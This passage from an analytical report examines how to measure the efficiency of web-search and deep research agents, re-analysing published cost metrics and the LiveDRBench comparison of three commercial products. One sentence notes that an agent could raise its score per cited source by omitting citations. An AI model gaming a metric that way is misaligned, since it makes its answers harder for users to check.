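The museum agent's cost is 1,200 + 11,750 + 2,000 = 14,950. If only a perfect list counts as a correct response, and this was the only question, the TPC is infinite. In a larger test, a failure adds to the cost without adding a correct response.

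Inverting a ratio of totals does not change the ranking, since the agent with the most correct answers per token also uses the fewest tokens per correct answer. Inverting each question's ratio before averaging can change the ranking. Agent A's calls per unit of F1 would be one on its first question and infinite on its second, so its average would be infinite.

Xie and colleagues base the weights on the prices of GPT-4o-mini, which charged $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and of a search service that charged $5 per thousand queries. Dividing the first price by the second gives the weight of 0.25. But at $0.60 per million, a half-cent search costs as much as about 8,300 written tokens, not 500. The weight of 500 fits the larger GPT-4o, for which *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) lists prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

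With a weight of 8,300, the average TPC of the six models whose searches Xie and colleagues counted would rise from about 730 to more than 5,000, making searching look far more expensive. The costs in *DeepStress* also depend on these weights, so the same caution applies to them.

Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly refused from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. It also doubled TPC, from 382 to 765. Someone who chose by TPC alone would turn search off and lose 13 points of accuracy on answerable questions.

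A poor model can also have a better TPC than a good one. Without search, Hermes3-3B had the lowest TPC (133) even though it had the lowest accuracy on answerable questions (35.0 percent).

Across both kinds of question, search raised the average share of correct responses from about 55 to 58 percent. If the nine models are treated as one, each additional correct response took roughly 7,500 tokens, or about seven cents at GPT-4o's prices. Many users, though not all, would pay that much, but TPC can't show whether the price is worthwhile because it leaves out the value of a correct answer.

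The o4-mini test described earlier shows how TPC changes as the search limit rises. Overall accuracy here is the average of two accuracies, one on answerable questions and one on unanswerable questions.

| Maximum search turns | Overall accuracy (%) | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9 | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9 | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7 | 6,510 |
| 11 | 60.8 | 7,666 |
| 19 | 60.1 | 9,120 |

Overall accuracy stopped rising after three turns, well before accuracy on answerable questions peaked, because o4-mini refused fewer of the unanswerable questions (46.3 percent by the end of the range, down from 52.3 percent at the start). TPC rose at every step, including the early ones that clearly helped. A rising TPC shows only that cost grew faster than the number of correct responses, so the extra searching may still have been useful.

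TPC also depends on the collection the agent searches. When Xie and colleagues replaced an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the average TPC of six models rose from 733 to 2,607, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4 to 70.1 percent. Comparing two agents' TPC is fair only if both searched the same collection.

In an appendix, Xie and colleagues compare TPC with other measures. One is marginal return on investment, which is the change in accuracy when more search is allowed, divided by the increase in TPC in thousands. The first search added 0.87 percentage points of accuracy for each increase of 1,000 in TPC. From five turns on, the ratio varied between positive and negative, reaching −3.6 at 17 turns, but these later values are mostly noise. The −3.6 comes from dividing a drop of 0.3 points by a very small increase in TPC, and several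 of the other changes in accuracy amount to less than one question.

They also tried to find the fewest searches needed for a correct response. They took trajectories that ended in a correct response, cut them short at different points, and made the model answer with what it had. On average, 0.36 searches would have been enough, compared with the 0.62 the models made. This method identifies wasted searches more directly than TPC does, but it takes several runs per question and leaves out everything the models did to reach wrong answers.

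In the appendix, Xie and colleagues also explain why they did not use Erol and colleagues' cost-of-pass metric. Cost-of-pass is infinite for any question the model never solves, while TPC is infinite only if the model gets every question wrong.

### Cost-of-pass

Cost-of-pass is the expected cost of trying a problem again and again until the answer is right:

cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt / probability that an attempt succeeds

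If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, it takes four attempts on average to get a correct answer, so the cost-of-pass is 40 cents. Erol and colleagues calculated cost-of-pass for ten models on six sets of problems, ranging from two-digit addition to graduate-level science. They estimated each model's chance of success on each problem from eight attempts. The models did not search the web.

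To avoid infinite values, Erol and colleagues assume that a human expert takes over whenever that is cheaper. They put the expert's fee at $58 for a graduate-level science question and $20 for a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. On the science questions, OpenAI's o1 cost $8.07 on average, though a single attempt cost only about 25 cents. Most of the $8.07 is the expert's fee for the roughly 13 percent of questions that o1 never solved.

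The size of the fee can therefore change the ranking. At American wages, o1 was slightly cheaper than o3-mini, which cost $8.18. When Erol and colleagues used Indian wages, o3-mini was cheaper, at $4.13 to o1's $4.24. A lower fee makes failure less expensive, which helps models that are cheaper to run but fail more often.

Eight attempts are also too few to measure a small chance of success. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts in two cases out of three, and its cost-of-pass will look infinite. The confidence intervals have a related problem. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, the 95 percent interval was $23.11 to $28.09, which doesn't contain the estimate of $18.58. This is probably because, when a model solved a problem once in eight attempts, about a third of the bootstrap samples contain no success, and the expert's fee replaces a cost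 of less than a cent. Resampling can't lower the cost of a problem that the model never solved.

Cost-of-pass also assumes that someone can tell when an attempt has succeeded. To show why this matters, Erol and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to answer multiple-choice science questions at random. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and costs almost nothing, so the cost-of-pass was $0.0002, far below that of any serious model. But a user who receives four different guesses still doesn't know the answer. One remedy they suggest is to require several successes in a row, since random guessing would get three in a row less than 2 percent of the time. Another is to add the cost of checking to each attempt. Checking is cheap for BrowseComp questions but expensive for a list of museums that may be incomplete.

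The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but in search the same failure can easily repeat. If the search engine has not indexed the page with the answer, or if the question leads the agent to the same misleading page every time, another attempt will probably fail too. The formula still holds for a single question as long as each attempt starts afresh. The chance of success on that question is then very low, so the cost-of-pass is very high.

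The error comes from running each question once and applying the average success rate to every question. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 percent of attempts, at 10 cents each. The formula gives a cost-of-pass of 25 cents, and three independent attempts would find the answer 78 percent of the time. But the agent may succeed 80 percent of the time on half the questions and never on the rest. Three attempts would then find the answer to only 50 percent of questions. A correct answer would cost 12.5 cents on the first half, and the agent would never find one on the second, however many attempts it made.

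In the experiment by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, some agents often found a sufficient document where others using the same search engine found none, so many failed searches can succeed with different queries. It is less certain that the same agent would send different queries on a second attempt, and an evaluator can find out how often its failures repeat only by running each question several times.

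Finally, F1 can't simply replace the success rate in cost-of-pass, which treats every attempt as a success or a failure. If an agent's lists cost 10 cents each and have an average F1 of 0.5, the formula would give 20 cents for a complete answer. But merging two half-right lists doesn't produce a fully correct one, because the wrong entries remain. Suppose there are ten museums to find, and each of two lists names ten, five of them correct. If the lists contain different correct museums and the same five wrong ones, the merged list has an F1 of 0.8. If they contain the same correct museums and different wrong ones, the merged list has an F1 of 0.4, which is worse than either list alone.

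Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their metric does not cover partial success, and suggest measuring the cost per unit of usefulness where quality varies. That works only if usefulness is additive, and F1 is not. A simpler solution is to decide what counts as a pass, such as a list with nothing missing and nothing extra. By this stricter standard, the top agent in *DeepSearchQA* cost 24 percent more per perfect list than per unit of F1, because its average F1 was well above its share of perfect lists.

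## What counts as a source, a step or a cost

In the experiment by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were almost equally accurate (69.2 and 68.6 percent), so which one looks more efficient depends almost entirely on the unit used to measure effort.

| Average effort per question | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Accuracy points per unit, Kimi | Accuracy points per unit, DeepSeek |
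|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search calls | 27 | 29 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Search turns | 27.1 | 19.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Documents opened | 1.2 | 1.8 | 58 | 38 |
| Final context (thousand tokens) | 93 | 89 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Kimi leads slightly per search call and by a wide margin per document opened. But DeepSeek leads by almost 40 percent per search turn, because it sent about 1.5 queries per turn while Kimi nearly always sent one.

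Using the median number of search calls instead of the mean would reverse the order in the first row. The median was 22 for Kimi and 21 for DeepSeek, which would give 3.1 and 3.3 points per call. A ratio of totals requires the mean, because the mean multiplied by the number of questions is the total number of calls.

Every unit misses part of the work, and each can fall while the agent does as much as before.

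| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | How it can fall without less work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results shown | Material the search engine returned | Whether the agent used it | Request fewer, longer results |
| Pages opened | Pages the agent chose to read | Text read in the search results | Rely on longer extracts |
| Pages cited | Sources a reader can check | Pages read but not cited | Cite less |
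| Search calls | Use of the search engine | Length of results, reasoning between calls | Put several queries in one call |
| Search turns | Rounds of reacting to results | Number of queries per round | Send queries in batches |
| Tokens | Reading and writing by the model | Search fees, work by other programs | Pass reading to a helper model |
| Money | Several kinds of work on one scale | Delays, work the seller doesn't charge for | Switch to a cheaper supplier |
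| Waiting time | The delay for the user | Total computing | Run work in parallel |

### Results, pages and citations

Agents read most of their text in search results rather than in the pages they open. In the trajectories that Liu and colleagues collected, extracts from search results made up 66 to 85 percent of each agent's context, and opened documents only 2 to 16 percent. Counting only opened pages as sources therefore leaves out most of what the agent read, while counting every result includes pages that the agent ignored.

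The evaluator also has to decide whether to count a page again when it appears in the results more than once. Kimi's 27 searches per question returned about 135 results, but only about 60 different documents. Its accuracy was therefore 0.5 points per result, or 1.1 per different document.

Someone who sees only the final answer can count only the sources it cites. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, which introduced the test collection Liu and colleagues used, Chen, Ma and colleagues asked agents for citations. The agents cited only 55 to 79 percent of the relevant documents they had retrieved. With the same search engine, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120b found similar shares of the relevant documents (51 and 53 percent), but Opus 4 cited 72 percent of those it found and gpt-oss-120b only 56 percent. Measuring effort by the number of relevant documents cited would make gpt-oss-120b seem to have done less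 work, although it made 18 searches per question and Opus 4 made 10. An agent could also raise its F1 per cited source by leaving out citations, which would make its answers harder to check.

### One call or several

In the museum example, the two queries the agent sent together counted as two search calls and one search turn. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) counts calls differently. CORE is a harness, the software that runs an agent's tool calls and returns the results. Its search tool accepts a list of queries, and each list counts as one call however many queries it contains. A call that finds nothing still counts, but an invalid one does not.

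One of their test questions asks for a band whose founder was born in May between 1981 and 1984. The agent sent four queries, one for each year, in a single list. This counts as one search call under CORE's rule and four under the rule Liu and colleagues used. Some search tools accept only one query at a time. The Tongyi DeepResearch searches that failed in the experiment by Liu and colleagues were lists sent to such a tool.

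Calls also differ in how much text they return. Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with three harnesses, including the one built for Tongyi DeepResearch.

| Harness | Accuracy (%) | Search calls | Tokens returned per call | Points per call | Points per thousand tokens returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7 | 4.5 | 26,316 | 18.8 | 0.7 |
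| OpenResearcher | 91.5 | 12.1 | 3,690 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CORE | 94.9 | 16.8 | 3,365 | 5.7 | 1.7 |

The Tongyi harness had the lowest accuracy but scored more than three times as many points per call as CORE, which had the highest accuracy. OpenResearcher ranks first on points per token returned. The Tongyi harness returns at most about 5,100 tokens per query, in ten extracts of up to 512 tokens each. A call that returned 26,316 tokens therefore probably contained about five queries, so GPT-5.4 would have sent more than 20 queries per question rather than four or five.

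### Tokens, helpers and time

Sending queries in batches saves tokens because the model rereads its history less often. Suppose an agent makes 20 searches that return 2,500 tokens each. Counting every rereading, it reads 525,000 tokens of search results by the time it answers if it sends the queries one at a time, and 275,000 if it sends them two at a time. Either way, it makes 20 search calls and ends with 50,000 tokens of results in its history.

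Total tokens read reflects this saving, but the final size of the history and its largest size do not. *CORE* includes the largest size, called peak context, among its measures. The saving is smaller in money than in tokens if the provider charges less for cached text.

Token counts can also leave out work by other models. When an agent opens a document in the Tongyi harness, a second model (GPT-5.1 in these tests) reads up to 95,000 tokens of it and returns the relevant evidence with a summary. Peak context doesn't include the tokens the second model reads. Vuong and colleagues acknowledge that the full cost also depends on such helper models and on repeated reading. They compare token counts only between runs of the same model, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

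An agent can look more efficient when a helper model's work isn't counted. Chen and colleagues added a reranker, a model that reorders the search results before the agent sees them. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4 to 47.1 percent while it still made about 8.7 searches per question, so its accuracy per search rose from 4.1 to 5.4 points. But the reranker could write up to 16,000 tokens of its own reasoning, which a count of GPT-4.1's searches or tokens leaves out.

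Waiting time matters to users, but it depends on the hardware and on how busy the provider is, and it doesn't reflect how much work is done in parallel. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the share of perfect lists from Gemini Deep Research rose from 67 percent with one sample per question to 86 percent with eight. If the eight samples ran in parallel, the user would wait only for the slowest, but the computing would cost about eight times as much.

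### Why reasoning steps are hard to count

Reasoning steps are harder to count than search calls, which software can log, because nothing marks where one step ends and the next begins. The museum agent ran its model six times, searched in three rounds and changed direction perhaps twice, first to look for missing dates and then for university museums. Its F1 per step is 0.11 if each model run counts as a step, 0.22 if each search round does and 0.33 if each change of direction does.

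Liu and colleagues identify changes of direction by comparing the wording of each query with that of the previous one. An overlap below 25 percent counts as a "pivot", and an overlap of at least 85 percent counts as a repeat. This rule gives the same count every time, but it compares words rather than aims. If an agent searches for "free museums Arvala" and then for "galleries without entry fee", the queries share no words, so the rule records a pivot even though the agent is still looking for the same thing.

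Other evaluators count changes of direction in the reasoning. LiveDRBench, a benchmark for deep research systems, compares systems by their branching and backtracking. Another language model often does the counting, and the number of steps it finds in the same reasoning may depend on which model is used and what instructions it is given.

The evaluator may not have the full reasoning, because some providers show only a summary. If an agent considers three ideas and drops two, and the summary mentions only the third, the evaluator can't count the other two. A provider could also change the number of visible steps by changing how it writes summaries, without changing the agent, so reasoning steps are the least stable unit of effort. Token count is usually a safer measure, if it includes the hidden reasoning.

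### The agent and its surroundings

How many searches an agent needs depends on both its own decisions and the retriever, the program that picks documents to match a query. Chen and colleagues tested the same agents with two retrievers on the same collection. BM25, an older method, matches words, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a language model to compare meanings. When GPT-5 used Qwen3-Embedding-8B instead of BM25, its accuracy rose from 55.9 to 70.1 percent and its searches fell from 23.2 to 21.7 per question. Its accuracy per search call rose by a third, from 2.4 to 3.2 points, with no change to the model.

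Chen and colleagues also report that the agents cost less to run because they read and wrote fewer tokens. That cost covers the agents' tokens but not the extra computing that the larger retriever needs.

Changing the retriever can reverse a ranking. With BM25, GPT-4.1 scored 1.4 points per call, below GPT-5's 2.4, but with the better retriever it scored 4.1 to GPT-5's 3.2. Memory may affect these figures, since GPT-5 answered 26 percent of the questions without searching, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's training may have included the questions. However, the ranking still reverses after subtracting each model's accuracy without search.

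The collection and the available tools also affect the results. When Chen and colleagues added more than nine million web pages to the collection of 100,000 documents, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4 to 7.1 percent. In another test, they gave GPT-4.1 a tool for reading whole documents. Its accuracy rose from 35.4 to 43.6 percent, its searches per question rose from 8.7 to 10.0, and it opened 1.85 documents per question. Its accuracy per call rose from 4.1 to 4.3 points if only searches count as calls, but fell to 3.7 if opening a document also counts.

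An efficiency ratio describes an agent together with its retriever, document collection and tools. The model's name doesn't fully identify the agent either. When Chen and colleagues changed the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-20b from low to high, its searches rose from 1.9 to 23.9 per question with the better retriever. Testing every agent with the same retriever, documents and tools isolates the agent, but a customer choosing between commercial systems may prefer to compare complete products, because they often include the search engine.

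### Prices as a measure of cost

Measuring cost in money combines searches, reading and writing into one figure, but that figure depends on what sellers charge. Gupta and colleagues thought that Gemini Deep Research was probably more efficient than GPT-5 Pro, "judging by the significantly lower cost", and linked to the two companies' price pages. They scored only the final answers, so they had no record of searches or reasoning steps to compare. The price pages are reasonable evidence that one system was cheaper to use, but prices also reflect profit margins and competition, so they can't show that the cheaper system searched less.

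Prices also change quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, and give the example of a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. That score cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, about 0.04 cents. This is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at a steady rate of 13-fold per year.

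*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold per year. It also cites earlier estimates by Erol and colleagues, whose cost-of-pass metric fell 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. By any of these estimates, a difference in dollar cost between agents tested a year apart could mostly reflect when they were tested.

The Epoch AI estimate does not cover web search, and search fees may not fall at the same rate as the cost of running models. The museum agent's bill of about 13 cents is 10.6 cents for the model and 2 cents for four queries. A rival agent might give the same answer with 5 cents of model use and 12 queries, for a total of 11 cents. If the model's part of each bill fell 13-fold and the search fee stayed the same, the museum agent would cost 2.8 cents and the rival 6.4 cents. The price change alone would make the rival go from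 slightly cheaper to more than twice as expensive. If evaluators publish token and query counts, along with the prices and their date, readers can recalculate the costs when prices change.

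## F1 per source in the LiveDRBench comparison

In *Characterizing Deep Research*, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared three commercial deep research systems, and the one with the lowest F1 had the highest F1 per source. The Microsoft team released a first version in August 2025 and presented a revised one at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. In the first version, they attributed the result to differences in how the products search. For the second, they counted the queries each system sent, and the counts fit only part of that explanation.

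### How LiveDRBench scores a claim

Microsoft's LiveDRBench has 100 tasks in eight categories. A system might have to list every film that meets certain conditions, identify a flight incident from a description, or find earlier papers that anticipate a research idea. According to the benchmark's documentation, the team collected the data in May and June 2025.

LiveDRBench includes several kinds of task made by reversing an existing test. In an ordinary reading test, a model receives a research paper and must report the measured properties of the material in it. In the reversed version, it must identify both the material and the paper from those properties. One task lists a band gap of 3.35 electronvolts, a binding energy of 60 millielectronvolts and three measurements of a crystal. A materials scientist would probably recognize zinc oxide without searching, but a system gets no credit for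 naming the material unless it also finds the right paper.

Java and colleagues call the material a claim and the paper a subclaim. They score each claim as follows:

claim score = agreement with the reference × average agreement of its subclaims

Agreement is usually 1 or 0. A claim with no subclaims, such as the name of a film, keeps its own score. Precision is the sum of the claim scores divided by the number of claims in the answer, and recall is the same sum divided by the number of claims in the reference.

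Suppose a reference answer consists of five datasets, each with a year and a place of publication, and a system lists four:

| Dataset in the answer | Name | Details right | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Second | Right | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Third | Right | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Fourth | Wrong | Makes no difference | 0 |

Precision is 1.5/4 = 0.375, recall is 1.5/5 = 0.30, and F1 is 0.33. If only the names counted, precision would be 0.75, recall 0.60 and F1 0.67, so the missing details halve the score.

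The rule is meant to keep a system from scoring well on answers it remembers. On the materials tasks, OpenAI's system had an F1 of 0.50 for material names and 0.74 for paper titles, but only 0.31 when both were required. An F1 from LiveDRBench is therefore not comparable with one from a test that counts only names.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each claim agreed with the reference. Since a reference list can be incomplete, the researchers also read every claim the evaluated systems made and added the correct ones missing from the list. They then repeated the grading by hand, and none of the three products' average scores changed by more than 0.01.

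### Dividing F1 by sources, branches and backtracking

The three products were OpenAI Deep Research, Perplexity Deep Research and the version of Gemini Deep Research built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them could be run from a program at the time, so the researchers typed the tasks into the chat interfaces. When a product asked for clarification, they told it to go ahead. Gemini wrote reports instead of following the required answer format, so the researchers extracted its claims by hand. *A guide for LLM assisted web research* describes the same formatting problem with Gemini.

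Averaged over the eight categories, F1 was 0.555 for OpenAI, 0.355 for Perplexity and 0.263 for Gemini. OpenAI came first in every category.

Java and colleagues analyzed efficiency using only the category about papers that introduce datasets. One question describes a collection of everyday dilemmas written by GPT-4 and asks what the collection reveals about the model's biases. The category has 20 questions, but the researchers could not extract the trace for one of them, which left 19. A trace is the account of its reasoning that a product shows in the chat window.

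They counted three things in each trace:

- **Sources** are the websites that the system visited. A program found these by matching patterns in the text.
- **Branches** are the different research directions, hypotheses or subgoals that the system pursued. GPT-4o counted them.
- **Backtracking events** are the points where the system revisited or revised its line of reasoning. GPT-4o counted these too.

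On these questions, F1 was 0.55 for OpenAI, 0.41 for Perplexity and 0.35 for Gemini. Perplexity's system scored lower than OpenAI's despite visiting about twice as many sources on average (over 40, compared with just over 20). OpenAI's system branched and backtracked the most.

The researchers then divided F1 by each count. Gemini had the highest F1 per source, followed by OpenAI and then Perplexity. Judging roughly from the averages, if OpenAI's system visited exactly 20 sources and Perplexity's exactly 40, their F1 per source would be about 0.028 and 0.010. Gemini, with an F1 of 0.35, would have to average fewer than 13 sources to beat OpenAI on a ratio of totals.

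But Java and colleagues plotted the ratio for each question, so a few questions that Gemini answered well from one or two websites could have raised its result considerably. They also do not explain how they handled traces with no backtracking events.

They interpret the results as three styles of search. Gemini "tends to terminate early", often before it has explored enough. Perplexity is "exploratory yet shallow" because it gathers many sources but seldom reconsiders its direction. OpenAI reaches the highest F1 through frequent branching and backtracking, which make it less efficient.

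Java and colleagues credit OpenAI's branching and backtracking with raising its F1 per source above Perplexity's, and also blame it for lowering OpenAI's overall efficiency. Both could be true, since changing direction may lead to better sources while using more computing. But they did not measure tokens, time or money, so OpenAI's greater use of resources is an assumption.

### How well the evidence supports the diagnosis

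Nineteen questions are too few to separate the lower two systems. If the gap in F1 between two systems had a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions, which is plausible for a score between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average gap would be about 0.09. Perplexity's lead of 0.06 over Gemini could then easily be chance, and OpenAI's lead of 0.14 over Perplexity would be only one and a half standard errors. OpenAI's lead is more secure than this suggests, because OpenAI also leads in the other categories.

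Perplexity's lead over Gemini on the dataset questions also comes from only one of the three task types. When the task was only to identify a dataset's paper, Perplexity scored 0.633 and Gemini 0.400. Gemini was slightly ahead on the other two, by 0.345 to 0.333 when the system also had to extract findings from the paper, and by 0.338 to 0.311 when it had to find and compare similar datasets. A general difference in how the two products search would more likely have shown up in all three.

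With only three systems, the link between branching and F1 could also be due to chance. If the two were unrelated, the system with the best F1 would still have the most branches one time in three. The link could also come from how the traces are presented. They are only summaries of the reasoning, so a product that shows longer summaries may seem to branch more.

The two counts also overlap. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to count each change of focus as a branch and each change of direction as backtracking. If a system gives up on one dataset and looks for another, GPT-4o could record both. The researchers checked GPT-4o's marking of the answers by hand but report no such check of these counts.

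Pattern matching is more consistent, but it can find only the websites that a trace lists. If Perplexity's trace listed every search result and OpenAI's listed only the pages that the system opened, Perplexity would appear to use more sources even if both had read the same amount.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody made Gemini search for longer. A low source count can't establish early termination, because it doesn't show that the missing evidence was still there to be found. Gemini may instead have sent poor queries, misread good pages or left required details out of its reports. Any of these would lower F1, and more searching would not necessarily help.

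Other results from the benchmark suggest that Gemini Deep Research had problems besides early stopping. Java and colleagues also tested ordinary models with web search, limiting reasoning models to about 30 seconds of thinking. On the tasks about earlier research, plain Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.307, while Gemini Deep Research, built on the same model, had 0.082. The plain model almost certainly searched less, so Deep Research must have scored lower for some reason other than stopping early.

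Perplexity's extra sources did not always help either. On the tasks of comparing similar datasets, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.345 under the same limit of about 30 seconds, slightly more than Perplexity's or Gemini's full deep research system.

### The queries behind the scores

In the conference version, Java and colleagues define the necessary queries for a question as the smallest set needed to find and extract the information it asks for, and they measure coverage as the share of that set that a system sent. They also divide each system's queries into dependent ones, which measure depth, and independent ones, which measure breadth. In the museum example, the first two queries were independent, but the query about missing opening dates was dependent because the agent could not have written it before finding the museums.

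The new analysis includes DeepResearcher, an open-source agent run with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to Paper Notes' *Characterizing Deep Research*, an unofficial summary of the conference paper, GPT-4o did the coverage analysis and DeepResearcher's average F1 was 0.075. The summary's flight-incident scores for two other systems differ from those in the 2025 version, but a mistake in that one category would not change DeepResearcher's average much.

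| System | Necessary queries covered (%) | Dependent queries | Independent queries | Total queries | Average F1 | F1 points per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 66.0 | 34 | 64 | 98 | 0.555 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity | 52.0 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 0.355 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 46.8 | 39 | 24 | 63 | 0.263 | 0.42 |
| DeepResearcher | 53.4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.075 | 0.75 |

The last column is the average F1 multiplied by 100 and divided by the total number of queries. Gemini has the highest F1 per source but the lowest F1 per query. Perplexity moves from last to first among the three commercial systems. DeepResearcher, whose answers were nearly all wrong, also ranks above OpenAI's system.

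These ratios are approximate. The 2025 counts come from the 19 dataset questions, but Java and colleagues do not specify in their conference slides which questions the query counts cover. If the query counts also cover the dataset questions, the F1 scores for those questions should be used, which would give Perplexity 1.0 points per query and OpenAI and Gemini about 0.6 each. Perplexity leads either way, so its low efficiency in the original comparison depends on counting websites rather than queries.

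The query counts are hard to explain by early stopping alone. Gemini sent 63 queries per question, over 50% more than Perplexity. It also sent more dependent queries than any other system, with 39 that built on earlier results.

Gemini still had the lowest coverage, at 46.8 percent, so it finished without sending more than half of the necessary queries. It may have stopped too soon, in which case a longer search would help, or it may have spent its queries on unhelpful leads and might just follow more of them if it kept searching.

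Another possibility is that Gemini ran many queries but opened few pages, relying on the extracts in the search results, which would explain its high F1 per source. OpenAI's system seems to have worked somewhat like this, visiting about one website for every five queries, if the two analyses cover similar questions. Perplexity's visited about one website per query. The source counts may therefore reflect how the products read pages, or what their traces list, more than how long they searched.

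The new figures support the explanation of Perplexity's results better. Perplexity sent only 15 dependent queries, less than half as many as either OpenAI or Gemini, which fits the description of a system that collects pages without following them up. But dependent queries made up 38 percent of its total, compared with 35 percent for OpenAI, the best system. Perplexity searched less overall, in both depth and breadth.

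Java and colleagues conclude that breadth of search is the bottleneck, citing a strong correlation between breadth and F1. Across the four systems in the table, F1 correlates with independent queries at 0.96 and with total queries at 0.90, but four systems are too few to determine which of the two matters more. Perplexity and Gemini had almost the same breadth, with 25 and 24 independent queries, yet their average F1 scores differed by 0.09.

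DeepResearcher's results are a stronger reason to doubt that conclusion. It covered slightly more of the necessary queries than Perplexity, with a quarter as many queries, but its F1 was barely a fifth as high. Even after an agent sends the right query, the search engine has to return a useful page, and the model has to recognize the answer and get the supporting details right. A weak model can fail at any of these points.

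Coverage also depends on someone's judgment of which queries are necessary. There is often more than one way to find a paper, so a system that takes an unexpected route could answer correctly with low coverage. The measure ignores how many other queries a system sends. Java and colleagues suggest that a deep research question typically needs at least ten queries. If a question needed exactly ten, DeepResearcher would have covered about five of them by sending ten queries, and OpenAI's system six or seven by sending 98. Some of the other queries OpenAI's system sent probably ruled out wrong candidates.

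The revised work seems to give less prominence to the per-source ratios. The conference abstract of *Characterizing Deep Research* replaces the 2025 sentence on sources, branching and backtracking with one about coverage. The slides don't show F1 per source either.

### Other tests and newer products

Gemini's last place depends on the kind of task. Microsoft cautions in its documentation that LiveDRBench does not represent every kind of deep research question, especially those where writing a long report matters. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes LiveDRBench for testing short, easily verified answers rather than long synthesis.

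The order is often different on tests of longer answers. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which presents a training method for deep research agents, includes scores from earlier papers for all three products.

| Test | OpenAI | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearchBench | 46.9 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| ResearchRubrics | 59.7 | 48.7 | 61.5 |
| ResearchQA | 79.2 | 75.3 | 68.5 |

Gemini leads on two of the tests and comes last on the third. Its two wins would be surprising if it generally stopped before finding enough material, although graders of long reports may reward good organization as well as thorough research.

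Newer versions have since replaced all three products. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Perplexity, tested the versions available early in 2026 on a benchmark drawn from requests to Perplexity's own product, and ranked that product first. A September 2026 leaderboard in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives a Gemini system built on Gemini 3 Pro an overall score of 41.4 on the DeepResearchBench II test. The version that Java and colleagues tested, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40.0. Java and colleagues' efficiency figures are for products from mid-2025, so a buyer choosing between the current versions would need new measurements.

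## Early termination, shallow exploration and over-searching

An agent may use few sources because it searched efficiently or because it gave up, so an evaluator also has to measure coverage, the share of the needed evidence that the agent reached. Coverage helps to distinguish efficient search from early termination, shallow exploration and over-searching.

### Telling the faults apart

Early termination means answering without evidence that the agent needed and could have found. The museum agent missed four village museums. If another query would have found them, it stopped too early. If they have no web pages, it was right to stop, even though its list was incomplete.

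Shallow exploration means gathering many results without following them up. The museum agent did this on a small scale when it took the dates 1938 and 1947 from search extracts without opening the pages. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) measures breadth and depth separately. In a simulated online shop, every product listed in the results counts towards breadth, but only those whose pages the agent opens count towards depth. A search agent can also follow up a result by sending a new query about it, so its depth measure should include those queries.

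Over-searching means continuing to search when it no longer improves the answer. Xie and colleagues define it more strictly, counting any rise in Tokens Per Correctness as over-searching, even if accuracy is still improving. They accept that the right threshold depends on the task. A casual chat can stop early, a medical diagnosis may justify a long search, and legal research has to be so thorough that the idea hardly applies. One fruitless search is not a fault in itself, because the agent could not have known it would find nothing.

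| | Answer quality | Effort | Coverage | Follow-up queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient search | High | Low for the question | High | Enough to check and complete the answer |
| Early termination | Low, or right by luck | Low for the question | Low, but would rise with more searching | Promising leads left open |
| Shallow exploration | Low, often wrong in the details | High | Many topics, few details | Few |
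| Over-searching | No better than at an earlier point | High | Stopped rising well before the end | Repeats, or queries about known facts |

How much searching is enough depends on the question, so an agent that sends 60 queries can still stop too early if the question needs 100. Microsoft originally attributed early termination to Gemini and shallow exploration to Perplexity based on counts of sources and changes of direction, and did not measure coverage.

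A short search can also mean that the model already had a likely answer in memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that agents answer many BrowseComp questions within very few turns, using one or two searches to confirm what they remember. Agents rarely finish this quickly on a newer set of questions where memory doesn't help.

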